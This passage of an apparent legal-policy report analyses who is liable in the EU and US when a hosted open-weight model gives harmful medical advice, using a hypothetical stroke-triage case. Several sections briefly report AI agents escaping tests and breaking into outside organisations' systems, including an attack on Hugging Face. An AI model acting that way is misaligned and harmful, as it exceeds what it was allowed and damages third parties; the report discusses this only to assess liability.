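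A company can also accept too much blame. Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, even though its partner had built the tests. This helps with repairs, because nobody waits for somebody else to act. But in an incident report, a company that takes all the blame could hide another company's fault as effectively as one that takes none. Even if the software company is willing to apologize for everything, the authority needs to know that the host's 4-bit copy may be unsafe.

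## Assigning civil liability in the European Union

To get compensation, an injured person has to claim damages, and go to a national court if nobody pays voluntarily. The main EU law for such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces rules from 1985 but keeps their central idea, strict liability. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

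### Which products the new rules cover

All 27 member states must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service from that day on. The original text mistakenly left out products launched on December 9 itself, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.

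Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its new law on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but on December 4 Austria still had only a ministry's draft. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so an injured person in a country without a new law may have to rely on the old one. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

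Products already on the market stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone years later. Lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. As Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out, a substantial later modification may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the kind of danger. Switching to a 4-bit copy of a model that gives more dangerous advice could meet both conditions. For a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's definition would probably apply instead.

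### Software is a product, but information isn't

The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It treats anyone who counts as a provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. A company that sells an AI assistant as an online service is therefore its manufacturer.

Courts haven't yet decided whether the new Directive covers harm caused by an AI system's bad answers. The manufacturer might argue that an answer is only information, which the Directive doesn't count as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old rules that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it had printed harmful health advice. But an AI assistant generates its advice by running, whereas a newspaper prints what somebody wrote. It would also make little sense for the Directive to include AI systems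 by name and then exclude them whenever they do harm through words.

### Where hosted inference fits

The inference provider is harder to classify, because an endpoint is both running software and a service. The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but it covers components, which can be physical items, intangible items or "related services". A related service is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. The Directive's examples include the live traffic data in a navigation system. An AI assistant that can't answer without its endpoint depends on that endpoint at least as much as a navigation system depends on traffic data.

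The maker of the whole product is liable for a component only if the component is under its control, meaning that it built the component in or agreed to somebody else doing so. In the Directive's example, the maker of a smart TV sold as including a video app is liable for the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. Merely recommending certain brands, or making it technically possible to connect them, doesn't count as consent. A software company that writes its product around one host's endpoint clearly controls the connection, but a company that lets each hospital connect any host it likes may not.

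| How a court classifies the endpoint | Software company | Inference provider |
|---|---|---|
| Software component under the software company's control | Liable for the whole product, including the endpoint | Liable if a defect in the endpoint made the product defective |
| Related service under the software company's control | Liable for the whole product, including the endpoint | Probably liable on the same terms, though the wording leaves some doubt |
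| Component that the hospital connected without the software company's consent | Liable only if its own software was defective | Liable if the endpoint itself counts as software |
| Independent service | Liable only if its own software was defective | Not liable under the Directive |

The doubt about related services comes from the Directive's definitions. The Directive makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable, but defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, and a service isn't a product. In the official reasons for its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German federal government interprets the Directive as making the provider of a related service liable alongside the product's maker. This interpretation doesn't bind the courts, but the Directive also lists providers of related services among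 the businesses it covers.

An inference provider would have trouble showing that its service is independent. The Directive excludes internet access because a manufacturer can't control it, but an endpoint produces the answer rather than just transmitting it. A company that only rents out processors, on which the software company runs its own serving stack, has a better argument. For ordinary hosted inference, the simplest reading is that the endpoint is software and therefore a product in its own right. On that reading, the inference provider is the manufacturer of a component, even if its contract calls the arrangement a service.

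### What makes an AI product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how the manufacturer presents it and who its users are. The Directive sets no error rate above which an AI product is defective, so a judge will have to decide whether, for example, one dangerous answer in ten is too many for a medical tool.

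Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so a notice that the AI can make mistakes won't protect the manufacturer. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful answer, because a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

To prove a defect, a claimant has to show that the product was too dangerous as served. Showing that a better version was available, such as one with a newer chat template or a more precise copy of the weights, isn't enough by itself.

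### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It sets no upper limit on compensation and leaves payment for pain and suffering to national law.

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't give rise to a claim on their own. If a faulty serving stack fills a company's software with errors, the company has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

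### Proving the defect and its effect

The companies hold evidence that the patient needs. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a list of token numbers.

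The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the patient sues only the software company, they may be unable to obtain the inference provider's logs, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patient therefore has a good reason to sue both companies.

National rules on disclosing evidence will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft covers only how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for refusing. The German government expects disclosure to take a company about 40 minutes per case. That seems far too little when someone has to find an old template, identify a copy of the weights and explain both to a judge.

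In several situations the court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
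| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

Defendants can rebut each presumption. The last one will probably matter most in AI cases, because the Directive mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and doesn't require a claimant to explain how an AI system works internally. Under this presumption, the claimant only has to show that the point is likely, whereas many national courts require a high degree of probability. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts appear to make the presumption even easier to use.

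Missing records can help either the claimant or the defendant. If a product lacks the logging functions that the law requires, the court presumes a defect. But an inference provider with no logging duty can say that it has nothing to disclose. Keeping no records is still risky for the provider, because it may then be unable to rebut a presumption or show that the fault was elsewhere.

An inference provider that deletes its logs after a week may also be deleting evidence it needs to defend itself, because claims can arrive years later. Injured people have three years to sue after they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Their right to claim compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

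### Whom the patient can sue

The patient's easiest claim is against the company that made the whole product. That company is liable for every defective component under its control, so the patient only has to show that the assistant as a whole was defective. The patient doesn't have to prove whether the weights, the serving stack or a missing instruction was the cause.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be made to pay the full amount, a rule called joint and several liability. The software company can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that someone else contributed to the harm, though the patient's own negligence can reduce it. The company also can't use contract terms to limit its liability to the patient.

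Which layer was at fault matters again if the software company is bankrupt. A patient who can sue only the inference provider must show that the endpoint was defective and that it made the product defective. The presumptions help the patient here too, but the provider can respond with replays showing that the original weights give the same advice.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that imported the product or component, or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A service that resells access to many hosts could count as a distributor, so it should record which host handled each request.

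A hospital that builds its own assistant on downloaded weights may be a manufacturer, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital isn't a manufacturer if it only uses a finished assistant.

### How the companies divide the cost

A company that has compensated the patient can seek repayment from the other liable companies under national rules on recourse. Under the Bundesregierung's bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. The companies therefore have to determine whether the harm came from the model, the stack or the way somebody built the product, which the patient did not have to do.

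The Directive gives component makers several defenses, which they have to prove:

- **The product's design or its maker's instructions caused the defect.** This would help an inference provider if the software company had ordered the 4-bit copy or supplied the outdated template. It wouldn't help a provider that chose them itself.
- **The defect probably arose after the component reached the market.** A developer could use this defense if it released sound weights and somebody else damaged them by compression. It generally fails for software that the manufacturer still controls, and an inference provider controls its endpoint every day.
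- **Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.** The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company happened to know. Kaya couldn't predict which compressed copies would change their behavior but could detect the change by testing. An inference provider that never tested its copy would therefore probably fail with this defense. Freeman and colleagues note that Finland's draft doesn't offer it at all.

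Contracts can change who finally pays. A software company can agree not to seek recourse from a small business that supplied a software component. Freeman and colleagues found no rule in the German and Slovak drafts that permits such agreements. Germany's government considered one unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows them. A software company should therefore check whether its host's terms exclude or cap recourse before accepting them, since it may have to pay the patient in full regardless of those terms.

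### Open weights

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It describes such software as having openly shared source code and a license that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 grant these freedoms, but Meta's Llama licenses limit them by prohibiting some uses and requiring very large companies to ask for permission.

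Even a model released under a permissive license may not qualify for the Directive's exemption. The Directive doesn't mention weights, and a model's "source code" could mean the weights alone or also include the training code and data, which many developers keep private. The AI Act's exemption doesn't require developers to release the training code or data, so a model could qualify under the Act but not under the Directive.

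Whether a developer is liable usually depends less on the model's license than on whether the release was commercial. A model supplied outside any commercial activity is not placed on the "market" as the Directive defines it, so its developer isn't liable, whatever the license. Even the most permissive license doesn't exempt a commercial release.

Software that is free to download can still count as commercial. The Directive covers products that a business gives away, for instance in a sponsorship campaign, and software supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. But uploading free software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless it happens as part of a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research is probably exempt, while a company that publishes weights to attract customers to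 its paid version of the same model probably isn't, though courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial. Januschewsky, a software developer who is also unsure of the answer, likewise thinks the business context matters more than whether the software is free.

When a company builds an exempt model into a paid product, that company, not the developer, is liable for the model's defects, including those the developer introduced in training. The company also can't recover the compensation it pays from the developer under the Directive. The inference provider can't rely on the developer's exemption, because it charges for access to its endpoint.

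### Claims outside the Directive

The Directive leaves other national claims in place. In Germany, for example, an injured person can also sue for negligence under the Civil Code, according to the Bundesregierung's reasons. The person must prove that a particular company breached its duty of care and was at fault. Such claims matter when the defendant isn't a manufacturer, as with most hospitals, or when the Directive doesn't cover the loss. The claimant then has to find out who did what, and may need to separate a model fault from a stack fault.

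False statements by AI products often cause losses that the Directive doesn't cover. In June 2026, a German court ruled on Google's AI summaries, which appear with its search results. If such a summary wrongly called a restaurant unsafe and customers stayed away, the business couldn't claim under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover lost income alone.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

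Calls for such a law returned in October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly sets duties and penalties and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

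The case for a new law is strongest for incidents like those break-ins. If an escaped test model damages a business's systems, the business can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the model may never have reached the market. The business would have to prove fault under national law, while the company that ran the test would hold most of the evidence. The Directive already gives people injured by finished products much of what the withdrawn proposal promised.

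### The stroke patient's claim

The triage assistant went on sale in January 2028, so the new rules apply. The patient can sue the software company for the whole loss, arguing that an assistant that tells about one in ten such patients to wait is defective. The 60% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury may fall short of the usual standard of proof in some countries, but it could be enough if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult. If the court awards €200,000, the software company pays and then seeks recourse from the inference provider, which chose the 4-bit copy and the old template itself and so can't blame its customer's instructions. If the court used the 86% estimate from the replays to divide the cost, the provider would owe €172,000, but the estimate's interval corresponds to anything from €106,000 to €192,000. The software company would bear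 the rest if the model's developer is exempt, unless national law requires the hospital to contribute for letting the advice reach patients unchecked.

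## Assigning civil liability in the United States

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Each state has its own tort law, the rules under which an injured person can claim damages, and judges have developed much of it case by case. An injured patient would mainly rely on claims of negligence or product liability. A negligence claim requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A product liability claim requires proof that a commercial seller's product was defective, and for some defects it doesn't matter how careful the seller was.

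### What each party could have done carelessly

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the defendant sold a product, so it can reach every company in the chain. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that negligence may become the main basis for claims over AI agents, and that courts may ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its AI vendor. In the triage case, the arguments might look like this:

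| Party | What the patient could call careless | What the party could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It released weights that sometimes misjudge strokes, without a warning | The weights did so in only 1.5% of replays, and somebody else compressed them |
| Inference provider | It served an untested 4-bit copy with an outdated template | It didn't know that anyone used its endpoint for emergencies |
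| Software company | It never tested the endpoint and wrote no instruction about strokes | It reasonably relied on the host's description of the model |
| Hospital | It let the advice reach patients without a nurse's check | It bought a product made for this purpose |

American courts give both sides broad powers to demand documents before trial, including from companies that are not part of the lawsuit. The patient could therefore obtain the inference provider's logs, if it kept any, without suing it.

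### Is a stack fault like a manufacturing defect?

Most states distinguish between defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of state law, says a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, even if the seller took all possible care. It also says a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

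A stack fault looks like a manufacturing defect, because the served model departs from its specification. A model fault looks like a design defect, because every faithful copy of the weights has it. If courts accepted this analogy, a patient harmed by a stack fault would only have to prove that the served model departed from its specification, while a patient harmed by a model fault would usually have to describe a safer model the developer could have trained.

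The analogy fits some accidents well. When Anthropic's routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers meant for another purpose, the affected customers got a service Anthropic hadn't intended to sell them, while other customers got the normal one.

A manufacturing defect claim works badly when the inference provider chose the change. Such a defect is a departure from the seller's own design, and a provider that decides to sell a 4-bit copy has delivered exactly what it designed. The patient would then have to propose a reasonable alternative design. One inexpensive option is updating only the template, which would have cut the rate of unsafe advice from 10.5% to 3.0% in the triage replays. The patient would not have to divide the blame between the template and the compression, only show that one affordable change would have made the product safer. Going back to the 16-bit weights is a weaker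 alternative because they need about four times as much memory.

The outdated template could be a manufacturing defect or a design defect. If the provider meant to install the new template and the update failed, the result resembles a manufacturing defect. If the provider had never planned to update templates, its design was poor. Ordinary software bugs raise the same problem. Every server may run identical code, which suggests a design defect, but the code doesn't do what its developers intended, as with a manufacturing defect.

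The weights are also hard to classify. Developers don't design each of a model's answers, but they may publish a description of how the model should behave. If a developer specifies there that the model should refer suspected strokes to a doctor, and the weights don't produce that behavior, the model also departs from its intended design.

The inference provider could also argue that it sells a service, to which strict product liability usually doesn't apply. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer, notes that American courts traditionally treated software as a service but that recent decisions have allowed product claims over software and AI. An inference provider's customers pay for work done on request and receive no copy of the model, which sounds like a service. But the work is fully automated and the same for every customer, so it has little in common with the individual judgment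 of a doctor or an accountant. If a court decides that hosting is a service, the patient has to prove that the provider was careless.

### When a host alters an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model resembles a company that makes a part for somebody else's machine. Under the component-parts doctrine, which many states follow, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

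A developer that released sound weights and had no contact with the host is in neither situation. Its position is weaker if it helped the host set up the model or published the faulty 4-bit copy itself. The inference provider also supplies a part, the endpoint, which in the triage case was faulty when the software company received it. The doctrine that protects the developer could therefore make the provider liable if a court treats the endpoint as a product.

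A developer that gives away its model's weights may have a further defense, because strict product liability applies to those who sell or distribute products commercially. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of product liability. A negligence claim would still be possible.

The developer could also argue that the host's change was an intervening cause, meaning an event that came after the developer's own conduct and contributed to the harm. This argument usually succeeds only if the change was unforeseeable, and compression is foreseeable. But the patient still has to show that the developer did something wrong, and foreseeing that others will compress a model isn't wrong in itself. The patient would have a better case if the developer knew that its model became dangerous when compressed to 4 bits and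 didn't warn anyone. For product claims, some states excuse the maker after any substantial alteration, while others do so only if the maker couldn't have foreseen the change.

### Who pays if one company is bankrupt

When several defendants are responsible, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. The jury can consider how careless each defendant was as well as how much each contributed to the harm, so it doesn't have to derive the percentages from replays.

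States differ on whether a defendant may have to pay more than its own share. Suppose a jury awards the stroke patient $200,000, of which $120,000 is for medical bills and lost income and $80,000 for pain and suffering. It holds the inference provider 60% responsible, the software company 25% and the hospital 15%, and the inference provider turns out to be bankrupt. For negligence claims, the patient would collect these amounts:

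| Rule | Patient collects |
|---|---|
| Each defendant can be made to pay everything (some states) | $200,000 |
| Each pays only its own share (Florida) | $80,000 |
| Shared liability for financial losses only (California) | $152,000 |
| Only a defendant more than 50% responsible can be made to pay everything (Texas) | $80,000 |

In Florida or Texas, this patient collects less money for every percentage point of fault that the jury assigns to the bankrupt host. The patient therefore has a reason to blame the software company's instructions or the hospital's supervision, even if the replays suggest that the serving stack was at fault. Under the EU's Directive, by contrast, the software company would have to pay in full.

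### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let her product liability claims go ahead (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than ideas or expressions within it.

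That distinction could make a stack fault easier to litigate than a model fault, because a garbled instruction is plainly a defect in how the software works. A company whose model gives bad advice on its own can argue that the claim is about the ideas in the answer.

The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. This suggests that a company can't get a product claim dismissed early just because another company's name is on the app. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The case therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot was defective or that a component supplier has to pay.

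### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the public shares. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation.

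The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with flaws the models could exploit. If the court agrees, companies will find it harder to argue that an agent's unexpected behavior was beyond their control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has found.

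Neither case decides when a company is liable for running somebody else's model, so they offer little precedent for a claim against a careless inference provider. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and designed the tests, so the court does not need to separate these roles. Garcia concerned the company that offered the chatbot and an alleged supplier of its technology, and ended without a finding on fault.

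### What the new laws and bills would change

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system (Srinivasan, 2026). They can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An inference provider that compresses a model has modified it, and one that runs it unchanged has arguably used it. The law leaves other defenses open, so the provider can still argue that the weights or another company caused the harm.

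The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and create a right to sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and any defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Lanphear points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, so courts would have less reason to decide whether a stack fault is one. She thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

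The bill defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system, including for use by others. That would probably cover an inference provider. But a deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it intentionally misuses the system or makes a "substantial modification", which has to meet several conditions:

- The deployer made the change deliberately.
- The developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it.
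- It changed the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use.

An outdated template fails the first condition if the host merely forgot to update it. Making a 4-bit copy is deliberate, but an open-weight developer would normally anticipate compression. An inference provider could therefore cause a pure stack fault and escape liability as a deployer. To avoid this result, the patient could argue that the serving stack is itself an AI system and that the inference provider is its developer. The bill's definition may be broad enough to cover the stack, because it includes any software that uses computational methods and facilitates predictions or recommendations.

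The same provider might have to pay for a fault in a model that another company developed. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. An American company that hosts a foreign open-weight model would run this risk even if it served the model without error. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm.

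Interest in AI liability grew after the attack on Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Hawley said of AI agents that "they're a product" and that their makers should answer for reckless work, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI but warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

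Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the "operators and developers" of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

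| Law or proposal | Status | Does it cover a company that only runs the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force in California | Probably, if running a model counts as using it |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Probably as a deployer, with limited liability |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced in the Senate | Unclear; Hawley described the other liable group as users who deploy agents recklessly |
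| CLAIM Act | Draft | Its published descriptions mention only developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Its published description mentions only developers |

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to naming the inference provider because it uses the word "operates". The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, and Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." That principle leaves open who should pay when one company creates a model and another company's software spoils its answers.

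### Should developers answer only for carelessness?

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing the developers of large general-purpose models because it is flexible enough for systems with many uses and takes into account a risky activity's benefits to other people. A developer would pay for harm its model caused only if it had skipped a reasonable precaution.

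Negligence is difficult to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has published a model bill for strict liability, argues that victims can't prove it when the decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few laboratories. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability. Under this doctrine, if a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, or does something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

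When the fault lies entirely in the host's serving stack, ordinary negligence gives a sensible result, because the developer of sound weights was not careless and the host is liable if it failed to test its changes. The malfunction doctrine could change that result, since a patient whose only evidence is a dangerous answer might get a case against the developer to a jury for harm the host caused. Lanphear notes that the doctrine, as usually applied in product cases, requires claimants to exclude other reasonable causes. Courts should keep that requirement here, and replays on a reference implementation would be a good way to meet it.

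Ramakrishnan also admits that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and therefore wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, in addition to liability. Inference providers have the same reason not to look for or disclose problems. If a host tests its 4-bit copy and finds a problem, the test results could become evidence against it.

### Should running advanced AI count as ultrahazardous?

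American courts impose strict liability on people who carry out activities that remain dangerous however careful they are, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because no safeguard can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a fast-changing field.

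Porcaro is unusual in mentioning the host, and suggests that the rule might make "a hosting provider and a model user" jointly and severally liable. Under such a rule, the stroke patient could collect the full amount from the inference provider without proving that anyone was careless.

The triage case probably would not qualify as ultrahazardous, though. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally depends on a risk of physical harm, which is a problem for claims over data theft but not for the triage case, which involves a stroke. The harder question is whether the danger remains despite reasonable care. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, regards this as the key issue for the most advanced models, since they need so much computing power that few people can train or deploy them. But many companies host ordinary open-weight models, and an inference provider can prevent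 a stack fault such as an outdated template by checking its setup. The ultrahazardous label therefore suits an escaped hacking agent much better than a badly served medical assistant.

### Should whoever deploys the model pay for everything?

A forum post written after the attack on Hugging Face, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes to treat an AI's actions as those of the company that deploys it. It argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm bears full responsibility, because that party then has to reduce the harm instead of producing paperwork to show it wasn't at fault. Under this proposal, Google would be responsible if it ran the open-weight model Kimi on its own hardware, but Anthropic would be responsible if it ran Claude on Google's hardware.

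Under this reading, the inference provider would pay for the stroke patient's injury, and nobody would have to compare templates first. That is fair when the fault lies only in the stack, because the provider chose the stack and could have tested it. But the provider would also pay for faults in weights it didn't train. A commenter objected that developers would have a strong incentive to release weights and let others carry the risk. The post's author replied that customers might then prefer to pay for Claude and leave the risk with Anthropic. This is plausible for large companies, but it gives the developer of a free model no direct reason to make the model safer.

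The post's proposal to apply the rule to criminal law too drew the strongest criticism. One commenter argued that a dog's owner should pay for a bite, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

Other supporters of deployer liability use "deployer" to mean the business that uses the AI. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, compares such a business with one that hires people for the same work. On that view, the hospital would answer for the triage assistant as it would for a nurse. This is simple for the patient, who knows which hospital gave the advice. But *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. The objection is especially strong for a stack fault, since the hospital can't see the template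 or the compressed weights. It would have to recover the money from its suppliers, and its contracts with them may not allow that.

Lawfare makes the opposite case, that an AI system's developer is generally best placed to prevent harm through its choices about training, design and safeguards. That is usually right for a model fault, but for a stack fault the same reasoning points to the inference provider, because only the provider can check what it is serving.

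### The stroke patient's case in an American court

Under current law, the patient would probably sue the software company, the inference provider and the hospital. The software company is the easiest target for a product claim because it sold the assistant, and the patient wouldn't have to prove which layer failed. The 60% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury meets the usual "more likely than not" standard. The claim against the inference provider is weaker because the patient must also show that the stack caused the advice. The combined probability is about 51%, and uncertainty in the replays alone gives a range of roughly 32% to 58%. If the court regards hosting as a service, the patient must also prove that serving an untested 4-bit copy with an outdated template was careless, and the provider will reply that nobody told it about the medical use. The hospital may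 owe a share of the damages for letting the advice through unchecked. The developer will probably pay nothing, since the provider altered the model's weights and the original version rarely gave the bad advice.

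## Setting terms between open-weight developers and those who host their models

The inference provider in the triage case could have avoided most of the unsafe advice by running the model as its developer specified. But a host can follow a specification only if the developer publishes it clearly, and common open-weight licenses don't require the host to follow it.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a chat model's weights with a chat template, recommended settings and instructions for a few inference engines. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists the settings used to test the model: a temperature of 1.0, maximum reasoning effort, and a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks or 1.0 for agents.

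The card also tells customers to send the model's earlier reasoning back with every new message. In its example, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can give them only if the software has sent that reasoning back. The failure is a deployment fault, like the Claude Code bug of March 2026, if the customer's product drops the reasoning, and a stack fault if the host's software does.

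Some developers also publish an official compressed copy. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so that training could compensate for the rounding, and it released the weights in that format. A host has little reason to compress them again. But a customer could easily get the precision wrong, because Hugging Face's page for the model labels it "8-bit precision". The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected, which works out at about 4.5 bits per parameter.

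Reference code is of limited use to hosts. *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's code repository for its open-weight models, describes its implementations as largely educational and not meant for production. Hosts instead run the models on engines such as vLLM and need another way to check the results.

A developer's published materials can also contradict each other. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, posted on Hugging Face, a user reported that the template supplied with gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's written specification. If the report is correct, no host could follow both, and the developer would share responsibility for any resulting harm.

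### Moonshot's test of its hosts

Moonshot went further than most developers and tested the companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the model calls a tool for the same requests, and whether the calls have the right format. The first measure is a similarity score:

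similarity = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (host's tool calls + official API's tool calls)

Even Moonshot's own API averaged only 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for the older K2-0905 in repeated tests, because of random sampling. Moonshot set the pass marks at 73% and 80%, respectively.

Karvonen and colleagues quoted scores of 61% to 72% for some hosts in 2025. In the results of November 15, 2025, four hosts missed the pass mark, with scores from 50.6% to 72.2%. The table shows them together with two entries that passed but often produced badly formatted calls:

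| Host and model | Similarity | Tool calls by the host | Tool calls by the official API | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovitaAI, K2 Thinking | 72.2% | 1,778 | 1,958 | 96% |
| Chutes, K2 Thinking | 68.1% | 3,657 | 1,958 | 83% |
| Groq, K2-0905 | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Nebius, K2-0905 | 50.6% | 644 | 1,274 | 84% |
| Together, K2-0905 | 80% or more | 1,266 | 1,274 | 72% |
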